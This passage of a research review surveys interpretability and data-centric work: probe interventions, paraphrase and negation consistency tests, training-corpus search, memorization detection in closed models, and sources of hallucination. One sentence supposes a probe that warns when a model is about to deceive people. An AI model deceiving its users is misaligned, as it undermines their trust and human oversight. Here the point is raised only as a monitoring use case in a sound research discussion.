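The table is also good evidence against the view that models generally don't use the information probes decode. On Llama 3.1 8B, edits succeeded 56% of the time on a larger set of facts, compared with 0.14% for random directions of the same size. Some edits also changed related facts correctly. When the researchers moved the Israeli city of Tiberias to Morocco, the model also came to prefer Northern Africa to Western Asia as the city's region, and Africa to Asia as its continent. Directions from an ordinary linear classifier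 trained on the same representations did worse at both decoding (0.55 compared with 0.75) and editing (0.35 compared with 0.56). So weak results from an intervention may be due to how researchers found the direction as much as to the model itself.

In *Decodability is Not Causality* (September 2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues examined a single successful probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model from 2024. They gave the model factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. The probe used the model's representation just before the answer and separated true statements from false ones with a score of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

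They then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a representation as a sum of a few features from a set of 16,384. They ranked the features once by how closely they aligned with the probe's direction, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to small changes in them. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though chance would give fewer than one.

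Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 flipped it on 27%. Removing 16 features that ranked high only for the probe flipped the answer on 6%, and removing random features flipped it on 1%. The next table gives averages over five repetitions, with 16 features in every set.

| What Tiwari and colleagues removed | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's output |
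|---|---|---|
| Features chosen by alignment with the probe and by activity | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Features high on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Features to which the answer is most sensitive | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's output three times as much as the features high on both lists, but flipped half as many of the model's answers. A list of the features closest to the probe would therefore mostly describe the probe rather than explain the model's behavior. The probe had still found something the model uses, because removing its whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers. The first row shows that researchers can use the probe to find influential features if they also consider how active each feature is.

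The effect is narrower than the word "truth" suggests. In one test, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False", so the removal pushed the model toward answering "False" rather than making it honest. The contrast between the sets also shrank, to 12.2% against 8.5%, when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. They studied only one model, at one layer.

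Both 2026 studies treat it as established that a model may not use the information a probe can decode from it, but neither shows Ravichander's direct influence. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* credits the point to Elazar and Agarwal. Tiwari and colleagues credit Hewitt and Liang, Belinkov's survey and Elazar, and do not cite Ravichander. Her result reaches them indirectly, through Elazar and colleagues, who cite it as a reason for amnesic probing, and Belinkov, who explains it in his survey. The distinction between decoding and use is also less settled than these papers suggest. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a 2026 survey of interpretability methods by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, lists probing among the techniques for finding the "causal components" behind a behavior. A probe alone cannot find them, although the survey's scheme follows probing with an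 intervention.

A probe can be useful without finding anything the model uses. One that warned people whenever a model was about to deceive them would be valuable even if removing the direction it found did not change the model's behavior. But it would have to work in situations unlike its training examples, which high accuracy on familiar data does not guarantee. Tiwari and colleagues cite a June 2026 study by Sahoo and colleagues in which accurate probes meant to detect a model's mode of reasoning had instead picked up the format of the task.

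## Consistency, memorization and training data, 2021 to 2026

Much of Ravichander's later work needs no probe. It compares a model's answers with one another, or with the text the model learned from.

### The same fact in different words

In 2020, Ravichander found that BERT often named the right category for "a robin" but not for "robins". *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner et al., 2021) extended this kind of test to many more facts. Yanai Elazar led the project, as he had the work on amnesic probing, and Ravichander was the fourth of seven authors.

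Elazar and colleagues' test set, ParaRel, contains 328 fill-in-the-blank patterns for 38 relations, such as the one between a person and a birthplace. Each relation has two to 20 wordings. For the television series *Homeland*, a model has to complete both "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___", and a consistent model gives the same network both times. Elazar and colleagues measured consistency as the share of pairs of wordings for which the model gave the same answer, using only the 31 relations that allow one right answer. They restricted the model to answers of the right kind, which made the task easier.

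BERT-large did best of the seven models tested, with 61.1%. When asked who made iCloud in three different wordings, it answered Microsoft, Google and Sony.

A high score on this measure does not require any knowledge. A baseline that always gives a relation's most common answer is 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate. Elazar and colleagues therefore also counted the facts that a model got right in every wording. BERT-large got 29.5% right by this count, compared with 48.1% when they used a single standard wording. They did not measure how consistent people are, but they asked graduate students to check a sample of the wordings. The students accepted 95.5% of the pairs as paraphrases, so differences in meaning can explain only a little of the inconsistency.

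Elazar and colleagues also looked at BERT-large's representations of the blank, which mostly clustered by the wording of the query rather than by its subject. For nearly all the models, the strength of the clustering had almost no correlation with consistency. The researchers suggest that distances between representations largely reflect features of a sentence that don't affect the answer. Ravichander had found something similar with probes, although a weak correlation across relations is less direct evidence than an intervention.

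### Changing what a negation applies to

Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović (2022) designed *CONDAQA* so that a small edit to a passage could change the right answer, which always stays the same in ParaRel. Paid online workers chose Wikipedia passages containing a negation, which could be a word like "no", a prefix as in "illegal", or a phrase like "with the exception of". They rewrote each passage three times, once to paraphrase the negated statement, once to change what the negation applies to (its scope), and once to remove the negation. They also wrote questions about what the original statement implied and answered them for all four versions of the passage, which produced 14,182 question-answer pairs.

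One passage describes a fire that destroyed nearly everything the musician Parsons owned, except a guitar and a Jaguar car. The scope edit moves the guitar to the list of things destroyed and leaves only the car as an exception. This changes the answer to "Was Parsons able to use his guitar after the fire?" from yes to no.

A model is consistent on a question if it answers correctly for all four versions. The best model in 2022 was UnifiedQA-v2, a question-answering model with 3 billion parameters that Ravichander and colleagues had trained further on CondaQA. Its consistency was 42.18%, compared with 81.58% for people. The gap in accuracy on single questions was smaller, 73.26% against 91.94%. Single questions are also easier to get right by luck, since answering "no" every time gives 47.75% accuracy but only 1.35% consistency.

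Ravichander and colleagues then took the questions that UnifiedQA-v2 had answered correctly for the original passage. After a scope edit, the model was right 91.03% of the time when the answer stayed the same and 63.23% of the time when the answer changed.

Newer models had made little progress by early 2025. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) reported a consistency of 45.9% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 48.5% for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on CondaQA's smaller development set. Neither model had received extra training on CondaQA. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* still included CondaQA among its tests in September 2026.

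Two other papers from 2026 suggest that negation remains difficult, though their scores are not comparable with CondaQA's. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* reports that models changed their answer in only 28.9 to 62.6% of cases when a negation was added to a question. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 86.6% for consistency across reworded versions of a logic problem, and GPT-5.4-mini scored about 60%. GPT-5.4 scored 50% on problems that put one negation inside another.

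CondaQA took about seven months to collect, and a language model might write such tests faster. Gill and colleagues, with Ravichander as second author, had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of CondaQA and of DROP, a reading test that involves numbers. Sixteen language-technology researchers generally thought its questions and edits followed the guidelines at least as well as the human ones. But the generated tests were easier. On DROP, GPT-4o answered both questions in a pair correctly 60% of the time with the generated version and 34% with the human one, and the other four models also scored higher on the generated version.

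The CondaQA results are more mixed than Gill and colleagues' conclusion implies. All five models were more accurate on the generated version, but only the three from OpenAI were more consistent. Consistency fell from 51.2% to 36.4% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 39.5% to 38.6% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Since an OpenAI model wrote the questions, some of the OpenAI models' gain may come from their similarity to it. The percentages also suggest that each version had only about 43 groups of questions.

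### Searching the training text

These tests don't explain where a model's answers come from. BERT's better results on phrases found in Wikipedia had already suggested that its training text influenced its answers, and Elazar and colleagues suspected that BERT was more consistent than its successors because Wikipedia made up a larger share of its training data. To check such an idea, researchers have to search the training data, which can run to trillions of words.

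Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, built tools for searching text corpora and counting their contents. Elazar led this project as well, and Ravichander was the fourth of 13 authors. The search tool is an index that returns every document containing a given phrase. The counting tool tallies features across a whole corpus, such as document lengths, source websites and phone numbers. It finds duplicates without holding every document in memory by computing a short code from each text and counting documents with the same code as copies.

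They applied the tools to ten corpora totaling more than 35 terabytes. Over 60% of the documents in The Pile were duplicates, partly because its creators had repeated some sources on purpose. About half of the documents were duplicates in RedPajama, a corpus made to reproduce the training data of Meta's first Llama model. About half of the image captions in LAION-2B-en were also duplicates, although short captions can easily match by chance.

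Elazar and colleagues also searched four corpora for the test questions of 82 benchmarks. If a model was trained on a benchmark's questions, a problem known as contamination, its score may reflect memory rather than skill. They counted a question as present if all the parts of its input appeared in one document. For 15 benchmarks, at least 5% of the questions were present in one of the corpora. RedPajama contained more than half of the questions for eight of these, and every question from COPA, a test of reasoning about causes and effects. They describe the other 67 benchmarks as not found. The search misses reworded copies and does not require the answer to appear alongside the question. Finding a question in a corpus also does not show that a model trained on that corpus memorized it.

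### Testing a closed model for memorized text

Companies such as OpenAI do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot search it. Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, devised a way to identify training data using only a model's answers. Their "information-guided probes" are cloze tests and involve no classifier.

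The test uses words that are hard to guess. A small model, here BERT, estimates the probability P(*w* | *c*) of each word *w* given its context *c*. The word's surprisal is −log P(*w* | *c*), which is high when the word is unlikely. One passage in the study contains the line "you are so far from my inner circle you're basically a hexagon", and few readers would guess the last word. Some unlikely words can be guessed from general knowledge, so the researchers can also discard any word that other small models guess correctly. They then blank out the remaining words one at a time and prompt the large model to restore them. If it restores at least two words in a passage of fiction, they count the passage as memorized.

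Ravichander and colleagues tested the method on about 8,000 passages, half from popular older books and half from books published in 2023, after the models' training data ended. They compared it with a common alternative, which gives the model the first 50 words of a passage and checks how closely its continuation matches the original. Each cell in the table shows precision, the percentage of flagged passages that came from the older books, followed by recall, the percentage of passages from the older books that the method flagged. Guessing gives a precision of about 50%.

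| Model | Blanked-out character names | Blanked-out words with low probability | Continuing the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.2 / 75.3 | 81.9 / 61.8 | 56.8 / 63.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 83.1 / 47.2 | 75.8 / 11.7 | 53.3 / 69.7 |
| Llama-2-70B | 75.8 / 29.6 | 64.9 / 8.5 | 53.2 / 34.7 |

The method was much less successful on news. The New York Times had sued OpenAI in 2023 and submitted 100 articles that it said GPT-4 had memorized. By May 2024, OpenAI's models no longer reproduced them word for word, so Ravichander and colleagues tested the models on hard-to-predict words instead, using 100 later CNN articles for comparison. With the filter, the test had 70% precision and 14% recall on GPT-4, which works out to 14 Times articles and six CNN articles flagged as memorized. On GPT-3.5 it did worse than random guessing.

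In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions published after the model's original training data ended, so they knew when it had seen the questions. The share of hard words it restored rose from 6.59% to 84.82%. An earlier method that used ChatGPT to pick the words showed a smaller rise, from 38.84% to 88.84%. This is good evidence that the test responds to memorization, but deliberate training on a small set of questions probably leaves a stronger trace than a document that appears once among trillions of words.

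When a model restores several hard words, the text was probably somewhere in its training data. That does not prove that the company trained it on a particular copy, because the model could have learned a line of a novel from a review or a fan site, or used general knowledge. Ravichander and colleagues report slight evidence that GPT-4's training data included ARC, a set of school science questions, because the model restored seven of 51 hard words. One of its correct guesses was "photosynthesis" in "Which of these is produced during ___?", which a student who had never seen the question might also guess. The books have a similar problem, since the older ones were well known and the newer ones were not.

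Failure to restore the words proves even less, since a model can train on a text without memorizing it. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* that most methods judge texts one by one without controlling how many of the identifications are false, so the results are not reliable enough for a copyright case. Their method compares the texts in question with others known to be outside the training data, and keeps the rate of false identifications below a chosen limit.

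### Where false statements come from

A model that states something false may be repeating an error in its training text or failing to use correct information it had. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) tries to distinguish these cases. It defines a hallucination as a statement that conflicts with established knowledge or is not supported by a text the user supplied. Ravichander and Shrusti Ghela contributed equally to the paper, which won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL, the main computational linguistics conference.

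HALoGEN has 10,923 prompts in nine categories. For each category, a program or a language model splits the answer into small units and checks each one against a source. For Python code, the units are the packages it imports, which a program looks up in the official package index. For scientific references, the units are the titles, which a program looks up in the Semantic Scholar database. For summaries, GPT-3.5 breaks the text into separate facts and judges whether the original supports each one. The model should refuse some prompts, such as a request to describe a famous meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died before Nietzsche was born.

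The language-model checkers agreed with human judgments 91% of the time on summaries, 92% on simplified texts and 83% on meetings that could not have happened. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025) used HALoGEN to trace individual errors, but only in six domains checked by a program. Ravichander was its fourth author.

Ravichander and colleagues collected about 150,000 answers from 14 models, the newest being Meta's Llama 3 from 2024. GPT-4's error rate was 3% on summaries and 4% on software packages, but 86% on yes-or-no questions whose answers it had to justify, such as whether 7,411 is a prime number. The 86% may be a poor measure of GPT-4's errors in general. Every number in the prime test is prime, and the correct answer to every question in the other two yes-or-no sets is no, so a model that tends to answer no in the first set or yes in the others can have a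 very high error rate.

They sorted errors into three types by their relation to the training data:

- **Type A:** the correct fact was in the data, but the model still got it wrong.
- **Type B:** the data contained the false statement, or a true one that the model took out of context.
- **Type C:** the data contained neither the correct fact nor the false one.

An error can be both type A and type B if the data contain conflicting claims. The mix of error types varied by subject. When models gave the wrong college for a US senator, the right one was usually in the data (type A). Impossible meetings were seldom type B, since the two names rarely appeared in the same document. Many nonexistent packages were type B because their names appeared in the data as something else, such as a file in someone's own project or a function in another package.

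Of the models whose errors Ravichander and colleagues traced, only OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, had public training data. They searched that data with the tools from *What's In My Big Data?* and found 28 of the 73 packages OLMo had invented. For the other models, they had to search substitute corpora. They found 21 of Llama-3-70B's 29 invented packages in C4, a large web corpus, and 13 of GPT-4's 25 in OpenWebText, a much smaller one.

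A match in a substitute corpus makes type B plausible, because a name that appears in one collection of web pages is likely to appear in others. Type C is much harder to establish for a model with secret data, because a fact missing from the substitute may still be in the real training set. Even for OLMo, the types show only what was in the data. To find what caused an error, researchers would need to change the training data and see whether the error disappeared. Ravichander and colleagues leave such experiments to future work.

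### "Internal beliefs" and trusted sources

Ravichander returned to probes as second author of *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), a study led by Benjamin Newman. The researchers studied which texts to use when training a model further so that it makes fewer false statements. They had models write biographies, plot summaries and medical definitions, split these texts into single claims, and removed the claims that seemed false. One filter kept a claim if the matching Wikipedia text supported it. The other used what they call the model's "internal beliefs".

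To read these beliefs, they ran each claim through the model and gave a probe the middle-layer representation of the claim's last word or word piece. They had trained the probe on claims labeled by whether Wikipedia supported them, about people and topics left out of the later training and tests.

The table gives results for biographies by Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2023.

| Further training on | Correct claims | Claims per answer | Refusals |
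|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Its own text, random claims kept | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Its own text, claims that Wikipedia supports | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Its own text, claims that the probe accepts | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

All the training made the model more cautious and its answers much shorter, but the probe's selection gave the best accuracy. It also did best in the other two subjects and with two other models, though in one case by only 0.1 points.

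The word "beliefs" is stronger than this evidence supports. The probe can predict from the model's representations whether Wikipedia supports a claim, but Newman and colleagues did not intervene on those representations to test whether the model uses this information when it writes. They found that claims accepted only by the probe tended to be less detailed than claims accepted only by the Wikipedia filter. Every version of the training text had the same number of claims, but the claims differed in length, so the probe may have helped partly by favoring general statements, which are easier to get right. These limitations don't count against the method, which only needs the probe to select good training text.

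*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026), with Ravichander as last author, reports that language models favor information from some sources over others. This preference can be strong enough to override the content completely, and simple instructions often fail to remove it. Khan and colleagues do not determine what causes it. Ravichander calls her group's work on such questions "data-centric interpretability".
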